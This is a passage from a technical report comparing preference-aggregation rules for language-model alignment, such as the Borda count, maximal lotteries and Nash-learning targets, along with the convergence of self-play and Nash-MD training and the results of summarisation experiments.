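In a Borda count with m candidates, a candidate gets m − 1 points from each voter who ranks it first, m − 2 from each who ranks it second, and so on down to zero. These points are the number of candidates that the voter ranks lower. A candidate's average points per voter are therefore the sum of P(y ≻ y′) over all the other candidates, and under a uniform μ

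P(y ≻ μ) = (average points + 1/2) / m.

The half comes from comparing y with itself. In the three-response example, A, B and C average 1.10, 1.40 and 0.50 points. The win-rate target with a uniform μ follows the Borda order. The fitted-reward target does too, because the fitted rewards rank responses in that order. Without a penalty, both targets put all their probability on the response with the most points.

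Germain Kreweras (1965) and Peter Fishburn (1984) proposed the maximal lottery, a distribution that no other distribution beats. It is also the solution to the preference game without a KL penalty. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves that this equivalence holds even when some voters are indifferent, if each of them counts as half a vote for each side. Ordinary choice data give the right counts if indifferent judges pick a side at random. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), voting theorists independently arrived at the same solution under the name "game theory method".

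The two rules can choose different winners. In an example from *Jackpot!*, two people rank three colours red, green, blue, and three people rank them blue, red, green. Red wins the Borda count with 7 points, against 6 for blue and 2 for green. The maximal lottery always picks blue, because three of the five people prefer it to each alternative.

The paper also trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 2,048 simulated comparisons from this population. The model almost always answered red when trained with PPO on a fitted reward, and almost always blue when trained with a self-play method that aims at the maximal lottery. When green was not an option, both methods led to blue. In a third population, whose preferences formed a cycle, PPO settled on one colour, while the self-play method produced each colour about a third of the time. The experiment shows that training can reach each rule's outcome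 in the easy case of one-word answers, but it is weak evidence about long responses.

### Tests of a voting rule

A rule passes the Condorcet test if it always picks the Condorcet winner when there is one. It passes the Smith test if it only picks members of the Smith set, the smallest group of responses that each beat every response outside the group. It passes the near-copy test if adding a copy of one response changes nothing except how that response's probability is divided between the copies.

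The Borda count fails all three. In the colour example, red wins the Borda count even though blue is the Condorcet winner and the only member of the Smith set. In the earlier pool of ten answers, one extra near-copy of C moved B ahead of A. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) shows that standard reward fitting has the same weakness, since adding responses that closely resemble existing ones can change the fitted reward substantially.

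This failure comes from giving every candidate on a list equal weight. If the copies of C share the weight that C had in μ, every average win probability stays the same. So when a developer samples comparison responses from a language model, it doesn't matter that one answer has many possible wordings, though it can still be a problem if the model writes that kind of answer too often.

The maximal lottery passes all three tests. The earlier discussion of the von Neumann winner covered Condorcet winners and near-copies. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* also proves the Smith result for Nash learning, assuming that no two responses tie exactly and that the penalty tends to zero. The argument is short. Suppose a policy sometimes writes responses from outside the Smith set. Consider a rival that writes only the policy's responses from inside the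 set, in the same proportions. The rival ties on average with the part of the policy inside the set and beats the part outside, so the policy was not an equilibrium. (If the policy writes nothing from the set, any member of the set beats it.)

The equilibrium does not always give positive probability to every response in the Smith set. In one of the paper's examples, four responses form a single cycle, but the only equilibrium gives three of them probability 1/3 each and the fourth zero.

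The maximal lottery does worse on another test, monotonicity, which requires that a response never lose probability because people come to like it more. Suppose y₁ beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃ and y₃ beats y₁, each with probability 0.6. The lottery gives each a third. Now suppose some people move y₁ above y₂, raising the probability that y₁ beats y₂ to 0.7. As in the example with three types of judge, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so the lottery becomes 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. y₁ has lost probability despite gaining support, and y₃, which beats it, has gained. Under the Borda count, the same change would have raised y₁'s score.

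| Test | Borda count | Maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Picks a Condorcet winner | Fails | Passes |
| Stays within the Smith set | Fails | Passes |
| Ignores near-copies | Fails | Passes |
| Extra support never hurts | Passes | Fails |

### Whether scalar rewards must fail

A scalar reward can avoid the Borda count's failures. *Statistical Impossibility* proves that, without ties, some reward agrees with every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. The colour example has no cycle, so a reward that ranks blue above red and red above green agrees with every majority. Bradley–Terry fitting doesn't find such a reward. The paper also estimates by simulation that, for three responses, only about 6% of the ways to divide a population among the six possible rankings produce a cycle.

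Other ways of fitting rewards do better. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) replaces the Bradley–Terry loss with a linear program, which finds numbers that satisfy a list of linear constraints. One version respects every majority when there is no cycle, but can miss a Condorcet winner when other responses form a cycle. Any solution to a second version also puts the Condorcet winner first. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports that Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) made fitted rewards agree with majorities by reweighting the ordinary loss.

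The same paper reports a result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF passes the Condorcet test if a single person labels each pair. With one label per pair, a response that wins all its comparisons gets the highest reward. But one person's label may not match the majority's preference. In the three-response example, A would win both of its comparisons only about 30% of the time.

Unanimity is a weaker requirement that one response rank above another if everybody prefers it. In 2024, Ge and colleagues published a counterexample for rewards that are linear in a response's features. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) revisits the counterexample and shows that any finite best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward satisfies unanimity if the data include every comparison.

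### What the KL penalty changes

A penalised target gives some probability to every response the reference policy can produce, so it cannot pass the Condorcet or Smith test as stated. Chen and colleagues therefore use weaker versions. When the reference policy is uniform, a Condorcet winner must get the highest probability, and every member of the Smith set must get a higher probability than any response outside the set. When it is not uniform, the same tests apply to the change in probability relative to the reference policy.

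For any μ fixed in advance, the win-rate target can fail to put a Condorcet winner first, as shown earlier, so it fails both weaker tests.

The Nash target passes the weaker Condorcet test when τ is low enough. In the three-response example, τ had to be below about 0.18. If A beat each rival only 50.4% of the time instead of 55%, τ would have to be below about 0.06. Majorities can be arbitrarily narrow, so no fixed τ is low enough for all preferences.

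The Nash target can fail the weaker Smith test however small τ is. One example is the cycle of four responses whose equilibrium leaves one out, plus a fifth response that loses to each of the others by 51% to 49%. Against the equilibrium policy, the omitted response wins 44% of comparisons and the fifth response wins 49%. With a uniform reference policy, the fifth response therefore gets more probability than the omitted one, even though only the omitted one is in the Smith set. Both probabilities are tiny when τ is small, so this failure has little practical effect.

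Near-copies can also change the Nash target if they make that kind of response more common under the reference policy. But the penalty reduces the problem with monotonicity. In the cycle with win probabilities of 0.6 and a uniform reference policy, a small rise in y₁'s support lowers its probability only when τ is below about 0.03.

### How accurate the preferences have to be

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, ask which other payoffs would pass the original tests. They replace P(y ≻ y′) in the unpenalised game with Ψ(P(y ≻ y′)) and again assume no ties. The game passes the Condorcet test if and only if

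Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) for t above 1/2, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t below 1/2.

Ψ does not even have to be increasing. If it is continuous at 1/2, the game passes the Smith test if and only if it also satisfies

Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2) for every t.

Squaring each probability, for example, passes the Condorcet test but fails the Smith test. Log-odds pass both when the opponent can adapt, but with a fixed uniform μ the log-odds target favours B over the Condorcet winner A. These results therefore depend on the opponent's ability to adapt and do not require untransformed probabilities.

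Shi and colleagues also treat a learned preference model as a distorted version of the true preferences. The Condorcet result still holds when the model's estimates are quite wrong, as long as they favour the response the majority prefers in each pair. The Smith result also requires the model's estimated probabilities that A beats B and that B beats A to sum to one. Shi and colleagues note that several models in use do not ensure this.

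When a majority is narrow, it is hard to tell which option it prefers. Even with 400 labels comparing A and B, far more than a typical pair gets, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so A's true share of 55% is only two standard errors above an even split.

### Counting heads and ignoring intensity

A common objection to all these rules is that a share of people measures how many prefer a response and ignores how much they care. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how much harm this can do. They give each person a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and assume that a person with utilities u(y) and u(y′) picks y with probability

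σ( λ(u(y) − u(y′)) ).

λ (β in the paper's notation) measures how sharply choices follow utility. Each person has their own utilities, so the population need not follow the Bradley–Terry model. A method's distortion is the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility the method achieves with unlimited data, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, the method achieves half the highest possible average utility.

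If each person supplies one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

D = (λ/2) (1 + e^(−λ)) / (1 − e^(−λ))

when there are many responses. The maximal lottery achieves exactly this. The Borda count's distortion is strictly higher, and at most D².

| λ | Chance of picking the better response at the largest utility gap | Maximal lottery | Upper bound for Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
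| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Some loss is unavoidable, as an example with λ = 5 shows. About 20% of people get utility 1 from response a and 0 from every other response. The remaining 80% get 0 from a and 0.1 from each of the others. The minority almost always picks a, while the majority picks against a only 62% of the time because its preference is weak. The group sizes are set so that every pairwise preference is exactly one half, but a gives an average utility of 0.20 and every other response gives 0.08. A rule that uses only these pairwise preferences therefore cannot identify a as the better response.

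The guarantee for the maximal lottery follows from the shape of the logistic curve. Let c = σ(λ) − 1/2. For a utility gap d between 0 and 1, σ(λd) − 1/2 is at least cd and at most λd/4. It follows that, for any two utilities u and v,

σ( λ(u − v) ) − 1/2 ≤ (λ/4)u − cv.

Averaging over people and over the responses of two policies gives

P(π ≻ π′) − 1/2 ≤ (λ/4)U(π) − cU(π′),

where U is a policy's average utility. If π is a maximal lottery, the left side is never negative. So U(π′) is at most λ/(4c) times U(π) for every rival π′, and λ/(4c) equals D.

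The proof still holds with the KL penalty. For any τ, the Nash target wins at least half its comparisons with any policy that is no further from the reference policy than it is, so the same bound holds relative to the best of those policies.

RLHF has no such protection. Gölz and colleagues prove that when the policy must stay close to the reference policy, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with λ. The following example adapts their construction, with λ = 10. Nearly everyone gets utility 1 from c, 0.1 from a and 0 from b, but two people in 10,000 get 1 from b and 0 from the others. Against c, b wins about 2.5 comparisons in 10,000 and a wins about 2.2, so if almost all comparisons are with c, the fitted reward ranks b above a. If the reference policy also almost never produces c, tuning has to choose between a and b. It favours b, even though b's average utility is 500 times lower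 than a's.

The win-rate target with the same μ ranks the responses in the same order, so it makes the same mistake. The Nash target avoids this mistake because its opponent must also stay near the reference policy. As a result, a is compared mostly with b, and it wins 73% of those comparisons.

This example is extreme because a and b must each make up less than about one in 21,000 of the comparison responses, even though the reference policy writes almost nothing else. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the comparison responses come from the reference policy itself. But they show that RLHF's distortion can be unbounded, even for a given λ, if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently.

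The best reply to the objection is therefore that inconsistent choices reveal something about how strongly people hold their preferences, and that the maximal lottery makes the best possible use of this information in the worst case. This reply is persuasive when λ is near 1 but weak when people choose almost deterministically, because D then grows without limit. A developer then needs other data, such as the amounts Whitfill and Slocum's participants said they would pay.

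### When a slim majority takes everything

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that, without a penalty, both rules give all the probability to the choice preferred by a bare majority. Cai and Zheng make the same objection to the Nash equilibrium.

The KL penalty softens this, but without regard to the size of the minority. If 51% of people prefer one of two answers and the reference policy is uniform, the Nash and win-rate targets both give the majority's answer a probability of 52.5% at τ = 0.1 and 73% at τ = 0.01. If the reference policy already gives that answer a probability of 90%, the targets give it 91% at τ = 0.1.

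Kim and colleagues want each group's favourite response to have a probability at least roughly in proportion to the group's size. A rule called random dictatorship achieves this exactly by picking a person at random and writing that person's favourite. But pairwise preferences do not determine how many people like each response best. Both of these populations produce the preferences in the three-response example:

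| Ranking, best to worst | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 50% | 50% |
| A, C, B | 5% | 0% |
| B, C, A | 45% | 40% |
| B, A, C | 0% | 5% |
| C, A, B | 0% | 5% |

A is the favourite of 55% of the first population and 50% of the second. C is the favourite of nobody in the first and 5% of the second. Kim and colleagues' method instead works out which group sizes are consistent with the preferences and builds a policy from that range. Here the range would be 50% to 55% for A, 40% to 45% for B, and at most 5% for C. The method also limits how much probability a group can gain by misreporting its preferences, and has a setting that moves the policy gradually towards the Condorcet winner.

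Shi and colleagues consider whether a different payoff could make a Nash equilibrium proportional. Under the Bradley–Terry model, they want a policy that produces each response y with probability proportional to exp(r(y)), where r is the reward. They call this preference matching. When there are only two responses, such a policy produces each one as often as people prefer it. They prove that no suitable payoff exists if the payoff must be a smooth function of only the preference between the two responses being compared, so that it can't depend on the total number of responses, for example.

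Their theorem concerns games without a penalty. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a log-odds payoff reduces the game to maximising reward, as shown earlier. With a penalty of τ = 1 and a uniform reference policy, the equilibrium is therefore exactly the preference-matching policy. Real reference policies are far from uniform, so this gets around the theorem but is not much of a practical method.

It is also unclear whether a proportional policy serves people better. Suppose 60% want the long answer to the necklace question and 40% want the short one. A policy that always gives the long answer satisfies 60% of requests, while a proportional policy satisfies 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%. Under the proportional policy, the minority gets its answer 40% of the time instead of never, but the majority gets its answer only 60% of the time instead of always. Proportionality is easiest to defend on contested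 questions, where it matters that a model used by millions of people doesn't always express the same view.

*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) chooses the lottery with the best worst-case result across several groups' preferences. When two groups have opposite preferences over two answers, this lottery gives each answer a probability of one half, even if one group is 99% of the population.

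### One lottery for everybody

When the maximal lottery mixes responses, a user who asks once gets an answer at random. If three equal groups have preferences that form a cycle, each person gets their favourite a third of the time. In this case, mixing satisfies no more requests than a policy that always wrote y₁, but it spreads the satisfied requests across the whole population instead of giving them all to the same third.

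A policy that uses information about the user can do better. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives an example with two equally common types of user and two responses. The first type gets utility 1 from the first response and 0 from the second, and the second type gets the reverse. Any policy that treats both types alike has an average utility of one half, while a policy that conditions on the user's type can reach 1.

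Their method learns a single policy from one comparison per person, and the policy's responses depend on which groups a user belongs to. The groups can overlap, so the method can't simply train a separate policy for each. With enough data, no fixed policy within the same KL limit beats the learned one by more than a small margin on average in any group. The distortion bound D then applies to each group separately. If nearly all of a group's members share a favourite that the KL limit allows, that group's distortion approaches 1.

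Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on comparisons simulated from people's ratings of four coffees. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. A language model has far more than four possible responses. The method also requires each user's group memberships, both in training and in use. If those memberships don't help predict preferences, the guarantee does not improve.

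### Broad acceptability against majority victory

The tests that the Borda count fails all assume that a majority should prevail, an assumption one can reject. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the Borda count as favouring consensus candidates and smoothing over sharp disagreement. In the colour example, red is the first or second choice of all five people, while two of them rank blue last. *Jackpot!* calls the choice of red counterintuitive, but a developer who wants an answer that nobody strongly dislikes might well choose it.

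Whether red is better depends on how people feel about their second choice. Give each person's favourite colour a value of 1, their last choice 0 and their second choice v. Blue's average value is 0.6 and red's is 0.4 + 0.6v, so red is better whenever v is above 1/3. This is consistent with Gölz and colleagues' results, in which the maximal lottery does better in the worst case but the Borda count can do better in a particular population.

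The strongest objection to the Borda count here is that red wins only because green is available. Everybody prefers red to green, and without green, blue wins by three votes to two. A defender can reply that including green reveals something useful, since two people dislike blue enough to rank it below green. That reply is reasonable if green is an alternative people might have chosen, but much less convincing if green is just red with a spelling mistake. In that case, ranking blue below both shows only that these two people's preference for red over blue is stronger than their dislike of the typo.

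## Whether training reaches the Nash target

When μ is fixed, each response's average win probability stays the same as the policy changes, so every improvement in the penalised objective brings the policy closer to the optimum. The Nash target is harder to reach because the opponent changes whenever the policy does, which changes the average win probabilities too. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes this as the method's drawback, because the Nash approach has to solve a minimax problem instead of the minimisation problem that RLHF solves.

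### Why self-play can circle

The most obvious procedure is to find the win-rate target against the current policy, adopt it as the new policy, and repeat:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( P(y ≻ π_t)/τ ).

If the sequence settles, it settles at the Nash target, as it does in the three-response example with τ = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy. There, the probability of response A starts at 0.33, moves to 0.26, 0.58, 0.57 and 0.53, and ends at 0.54.

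The procedure can fail when preferences are cyclic. In the three judges' cycle, y₁ beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃ and y₃ beats y₁, each with probability 2/3. At equilibrium each response has probability 1/3. Without a penalty, the best reply to a policy that always writes y₁ is to always write y₃. The best reply to that is always y₂, and the next is always y₁ again, so the replies repeat without ever reaching the equilibrium.

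A KL penalty with weight τ makes the replies less extreme. With a uniform reference policy, each round rotates a small deviation from equilibrium by 90 degrees and multiplies its size by a/(τ√3), where a is how far each win probability exceeds one half, here 1/6. The deviation roughly halves each round at τ = 0.2, but at τ = 0.05 it nearly doubles and the policy never settles.

Smaller steps help. Self-play with step size η moves only part of the way towards the best reply:

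π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) π_ref(y)^(ητ) exp( η P(y ≻ π_t) ).

Setting η = 1/τ gives the full reply again. At τ = 0.05, that means η = 20, but small deviations in this cycle die out if η is below about 8.5. Without a penalty, they don't die out at any step size, and at η = 1 the distance from equilibrium doubles about every 150 steps.

The average of all the policies so far can converge even when the latest one keeps circling. But to use that average, a developer would have to store every past version of the model and pick one at random for each answer. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) therefore considers it more desirable for the last policy to converge, since the developer will use that one.

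The extragradient method stops the circling by taking a trial step, evaluating the preferences against the trial policy, and using those preferences to update the original policy. In the same cycle, with no penalty and η = 1, the distance from equilibrium halves about every 150 steps. Each update requires two rounds of comparisons. Optimistic methods avoid the second round by extrapolating from the previous step's preferences, and *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) gives a convergence guarantee for one such method without a regulariser.

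### Nash-MD step by step

Munos and colleagues instead change the opponent. Their algorithm, Nash-MD (MD stands for mirror descent), starts each step by mixing the current policy with the reference policy:

π_mix(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) π_ref(y)^(ητ).

This is a geometric mixture, which averages the logarithms of the two probabilities. The algorithm then improves on the mixture by playing against it:

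π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_mix(y) exp( η P(y ≻ π_mix) ).

Self-play starts from the same mixture but plays against the current policy, π_t. The mixture π_mix lies between π_t and the reference policy, so it varies less than π_t does.

Writing π* for the Nash target, Munos and colleagues prove that each step satisfies

KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ) KL(π* ‖ π_t) + 2η².

The first term shrinks the distance by a constant proportion, and the second is the error from taking a step of finite size. With a constant η, the bound never falls below 2η/τ, so the steps have to get smaller. Munos and colleagues use η = 2/(τ(t + 2)) at step t, counting from zero. If the distance at step t is at most 8/(τ²(t + 1)), then the distance at the next step is at most

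(8/τ²) [ t/((t + 1)(t + 2)) + 1/(t + 2)² ],

which is less than 8/(τ²(t + 2)). After T steps, therefore,

KL(π* ‖ π_T) ≤ 8/(τ²(T + 1)).

At the first step, ητ is 1, so the mixture is the reference policy and the new policy is the win-rate target with μ = π_ref. In the three-response example at τ = 0.1, A's probabilities after steps one to six are 0.26, 0.36, 0.42, 0.45, 0.48 and 0.49. A overtakes B at the sixth step, when the divergence from the Nash target is about 0.01. The bound guarantees a divergence that small only after about 80,000 steps, so it is a poor guide to how long training takes.

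One advantage of the bound is that it does not depend on how rare any response is. Munos and colleagues compare it with an earlier result for self-play, in which the speed of convergence depends on the smallest nonzero probability that the reference policy gives any response. For long responses from a language model, that probability is close to zero.

The proof assumes that each response's probability can be adjusted separately and that the preferences are known exactly. Neither assumption holds for a language model. Sampling from the geometric mixture is also infeasible, because normalising it requires a sum over all possible responses. Implementations instead mix the two models' probabilities one token at a time, which gives a different distribution.

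They also usually fix the mixing weight w in π_mix ∝ π^(1−w) π_ref^w. The policy then stops changing when it is the best reply to the mixture, and this policy is not quite the Nash target. Calandriello and colleagues prove that at this point the mixture is the Nash target for a larger penalty, τ/(1 − w). At w = 0 the procedure is self-play, and at w = 1 it trains the policy towards the win-rate target with μ = π_ref.

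In the three-response example at τ = 0.1, a weight of 0.125 barely changes the probabilities. A, B and C get 0.53, 0.42 and 0.05, compared with 0.54, 0.41 and 0.05 at the Nash target. With a weight of 0.5 they get 0.47, 0.49 and 0.04, so B is ahead again.

### Online IPO and the proximal-point method

IPO's squared loss also leads to the Nash target if the developer draws both responses in each pair from the current policy. For a fixed μ, the loss is smallest at the win-rate target for that μ. When training no longer changes the policy, μ is the policy itself, so the policy must be its own best reply. Calandriello and colleagues call this method online IPO and prove that its expected gradient points in the same direction as the self-play gradient. The online IPO gradient leaves out the policy's effect on which pairs are sampled.

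If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the RLHF policy is a stationary point of online DPO. With only two responses, online DPO's stationary point differs from the Nash target unless people are evenly split between them.

Training would stop at a stationary point, but it may never reach one. Tiapkin and colleagues study whether it does when the policy has shared parameters, as a neural network does. They show that a standard low-noise version of self-play has the same gradient as online IPO on every sample, apart from scaling and the clipping of extreme values, so one proof covers both. The latest policy converges with high probability, but the proof requires that a small gradient implies a nearly optimal reply, that τ is large enough relative to how quickly the policy changes with its parameters, and that the number of comparisons per update grows during training.

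Tiapkin and colleagues do not know whether the method itself needs a minimum τ or only their proof does. In their small experiments with weak penalties, the distance from equilibrium did not fall steadily, which suggests that the difficulty is not only in the proof.

They address this with a proximal-point method, which divides training into rounds and, in each round, adds a second penalty for moving away from the previous round's final policy. The stronger total penalty makes each round's game easier to solve. Once the policy stops changing between rounds, the second penalty has no effect, so the final target is still the Nash target for the original τ. The method needs no minimum τ. The practical implementation, Nash Prox, replaces the previous round's policy with a model whose weights are a moving average of past weights.

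| Method | Where it stops | Convergence result |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play and online IPO | Nash target | Tiapkin and colleagues: converges if τ is large enough |
| Nash-MD with a shrinking weight | Nash target | Munos and colleagues: divergence at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)) |
| Nash-MD with a fixed weight | Best reply to the mixture | Calandriello and colleagues identify the stopping point only |
| Proximal-point self-play | Nash target | Tiapkin and colleagues: converges without a minimum τ |

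All these results take a source of preference judgements as given. In practice, a developer may need to collect new judgements as the policy writes new kinds of response. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) describes this as a joint problem of optimisation and coverage, and says there are comparatively few theoretical results on it.

### Repeated rounds of training

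Developers often train in rounds. They release a model, collect comparisons of its answers, train the next model on them, and sometimes make the latest model the new reference policy. Chen and colleagues study this process with IPO, assuming that each round reaches its optimum. In this report's notation, one round is

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^α π_ref(y)^(1−α) exp( P(y ≻ μ_t)/τ ).

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how closely the reference policy follows the latest model. The comparison distribution μ_t takes a share λ of its responses from the latest model and the rest from a fixed source.

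If the process settles, the factor π_t^α has the same effect as a weaker penalty. The final policy π satisfies

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( P(y ≻ μ)/((1 − α)τ) ),

where μ is the final comparison distribution. With λ = 1 this is the Nash target for a penalty of (1 − α)τ, and with λ = 0 it is the win-rate target for the same penalty. A developer who sets α to 0.9 is therefore working towards a policy with a tenth of the penalty that each round appears to impose.

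The process does not always settle. Chen and colleagues take a cycle of three responses in which each win has probability 1/2 + a, with a uniform reference policy and a uniform fixed source. The policy oscillates around the equilibrium without converging if

α² + a²λ²/(3τ²) > 1.

At α = 0 and λ = 1, this is the condition found earlier for repeated best replies. If the latest model always becomes the reference policy (α = 1), the policy oscillates at any τ, as long as some comparison responses come from the latest model.

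They also prove that, for any preferences, the process converges to a single policy from any starting point if

α + λ‖P − 1/2‖/(2τ) < 1.

Here ‖P − 1/2‖ is the largest singular value of the table of preference probabilities with one half subtracted from each entry. For the three-judge cycle it is about 0.29. With α = 0 and λ = 1, training is therefore certain to converge when τ is above 0.144 and certain to oscillate when τ is below 0.096.

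This condition is much stricter than necessary when there are many responses. If all judges agreed on a strict ranking of 1,000 responses, the singular value would be about 318 and τ would have to exceed 159. A simple argument gives a condition that does not depend on the number of responses. Suppose two policies differ by at most R in the log-ratio they give any two responses. Their probabilities then differ by at most R/2 in total, so switching from one policy to the other changes the gap between two responses' average win probabilities by at most λR/2. After one round, the log-ratios differ by at most (α + λ/(2τ))R. This difference shrinks to zero over many rounds whenever α + λ/(2τ) is below 1. At α = 0 and λ = 1, any τ above one half is enough.

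Strongly transitive preferences lead to a different problem. Chen and colleagues also assume that each response does strictly better than the one ranked below it against at least one opponent. Under these assumptions, if α = 1, the policy converges to one that always produces the top response. If α < 1 and some comparison responses still come from the fixed source, the top response's final probability can be made arbitrarily close to 1 by making (1 − α)τ/λ small enough.

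The policy collapses because repeated rounds weaken the penalty. With α = 1 and a fixed μ, T rounds at penalty τ lead to the same policy as one round at penalty τ/T. Ten rounds at τ = 1 therefore have the same effect as one round at τ = 0.1. A developer who measures divergence from the previous model may see only a small change in each round, while the divergence from the original model keeps growing.

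Chen and colleagues simulated both problems on tables built from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored each response on several attributes. For each table, they took four responses to a prompt, chose an attribute at random for each pair, and applied the logistic function to the difference between the pair's scores. They ran the process for 3,000 rounds on each of the resulting 118 cyclic tables and 4,924 strongly transitive ones. On the cyclic tables, the oscillations grew stronger on average as α or λ/τ increased, though the amount varied widely between tables. On the strongly transitive tables, the same increases moved the policy towards a single response.

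The counts don't show how common cycles are, because every cycle comes from switching attributes between pairs. If the researchers had used one attribute for all the pairs in a table, its preferences would have followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly and could not have formed a cycle. The simulations show what repeated training does once a cycle exists. They use exact preference probabilities and solve each round perfectly, so they leave out the errors of real training.

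### The first summarisation experiments

Munos and colleagues tested Nash-MD on summarising online posts. They trained models with several mixing weights, along with an RLHF model, and used PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, to compare the summaries. The settings for the Nash-type methods differed only in the opponent.

| Training method | Preferred to RLHF | Preferred to the initial model |
|---|---|---|
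| Self-play (w = 0) | 48.9% | 98.3% |
| Nash-MD, w = 0.125 | 59.8% | 98.2% |
| Nash-MD, w = 0.25 | 51.9% | 98.9% |
| Nash-MD, w = 0.375 | 56.1% | 98.7% |
| Nash-MD, w = 0.5 | 50.1% | 98.5% |
| Nash-MD, w = 0.75 | 28.4% | 96.5% |
| Best response to the initial model (w = 1) | 14.8% | 94.3% |
| RLHF | – | 99.0% |

Munos and colleagues caution that the comparison behind the 59.8% figure was not meant to rank the methods. They did not tune each method thoroughly. RLHF also used a reward model while the other methods used a preference model, and the quality of those models affects the results. Later work still cites the figure as a result for Nash learning.

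The mildest mixture, with a weight of 0.125, beat self-play 59.2% of the time, although such a small weight should barely change the target. The win rates against RLHF also fall, rise and fall again as the weight increases from 0.125 to 0.5. Both results are more likely to come from differences in how training went than from differences between the targets.

The poor result for best response is more informative, because this method trains directly against the initial model yet had the lowest win rate against it. This is probably because the same τ restrains a policy more when its opponent is easy to beat, as in the earlier example with two good responses and a poor one. Once a policy wins about 94% of its comparisons, further improvement in quality hardly raises its win rate.

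The mildest mixture beat all 13 other models in the comparison, which is encouraging for a method that aims not to lose to any rival. But nobody had trained those models to beat it, and the equilibrium guarantee is about the best possible rival. The results also contain a small cycle in which RLHF beat self-play, self-play beat a model with averaged weights, and that model beat RLHF, each with a win rate of only about 51%.

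In a second summarisation experiment, Calandriello and colleagues tuned each method separately and repeated the training three times. Their policy had 770 million parameters, and PaLM 2 was again the judge. Online IPO won 79% of comparisons against ordinary RLHF, 61% against online DPO and 62% against Nash-MD. Its win over Nash-MD is surprising because the two methods have nearly the same target when Nash-MD's mixing weight is small. One difference is that online IPO adjusts the probabilities of both responses in each pair, which can make its updates less noisy.

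The comparison with RLHF was less even. The researchers first chose the RLHF model based on its results against the initial model after 10,000 training steps. For each of the other methods, they then took runs of up to 30,000 steps and picked the version with the highest win rate against that RLHF model.

### Newer comparisons

Tiapkin and colleagues compared three online methods (Nash Prox, DPO and IPO) on Gemma-3-4B, an open Google model with 4 billion parameters. A 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model judged the pairs during training, and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model judged the results. Nash Prox beat DPO 53.4% of the time and IPO 56.3%, with a margin of error of 1.7 percentage points. All three methods beat the initial model more than 93% of the time.

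Online DPO also beat online IPO, by 52.8% to 47.2%. Online IPO, unlike online DPO, shares its target with Nash Prox, so it should have done better if the choice of target were the main influence. The extra penalty that stabilises Nash Prox seems to have mattered more than the target. The researchers left out Nash-MD and an extragradient method because the available implementations were too slow, taking roughly a thousand GPU-hours per configuration.

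They could include both in a simulated game with known preferences, where they could measure the distance from equilibrium directly. Nash Prox came closest to equilibrium. The extragradient method's look-ahead step was not enough to stabilise training with a neural network, and online DPO diverged. The theory therefore predicts which methods approach the equilibrium in a setting where researchers can check. On the language model, the same differences in method produced much smaller differences in win rate.

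Horwitz and colleagues trained models on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harm, and tested them against eight opponents. A model won a comparison only if its answer was both preferred and safer. On the hardest eighth of a random set of prompts, online IPO won 27% of the time, Nash-MD 23% and an extragradient method 28%. The reported uncertainties were 8 to 12 percentage points, so these results don't show that any of the three is better.

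An extragradient model released by another team had a win rate of only 5% on the same prompts. When Horwitz and colleagues retrained it in their own set-up, it reached the 28% above. The set-up evidently mattered far more than the choice among the three algorithms. Win rates also varied a lot between prompts. On the hardest quarter of the random prompts, online IPO's win rate was only 56% of its overall average.

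### When optimisation matters more than the objective

The most direct evidence comes from Zhang and Ranganath's experiment, described earlier. Across its 72 settings, lower training loss was associated with a higher test win rate (p = 0.00008). The penalty strength (p = 0.13), the source of preferences (p = 0.97) and the transformation (p between 0.54 and 0.87) were not statistically significant predictors of the win rate.

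Some correlation between training loss and win rate is expected, because the loss is a penalised form of win rate. It is also odd to pool losses under different transformations and penalties, since they are on different scales. The more interesting result is that the other choices did not predict anything, though the large noise in training could hide modest effects.

In one setting, training clearly failed to reach its target. The setting used the win-rate target with τ = 1 and the starting model as both opponent and reference policy. The starting model scores one half against itself and incurs no KL penalty, so the optimum must win at least half of its comparisons. On one dataset, the trained model won only 45%, even though the judge that evaluated it had also supplied exact preference probabilities during training. Neither a wrong preference model nor the choice of target can explain this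 result.

Zhang and Ranganath recommend running training several times and working on better optimisation methods. Their experiments used a fixed opponent, so they did not test Nash methods. But the same problem probably affects Nash methods too, because their opponent moves during training, which makes optimisation harder.

### When the training judge resembles the test judge

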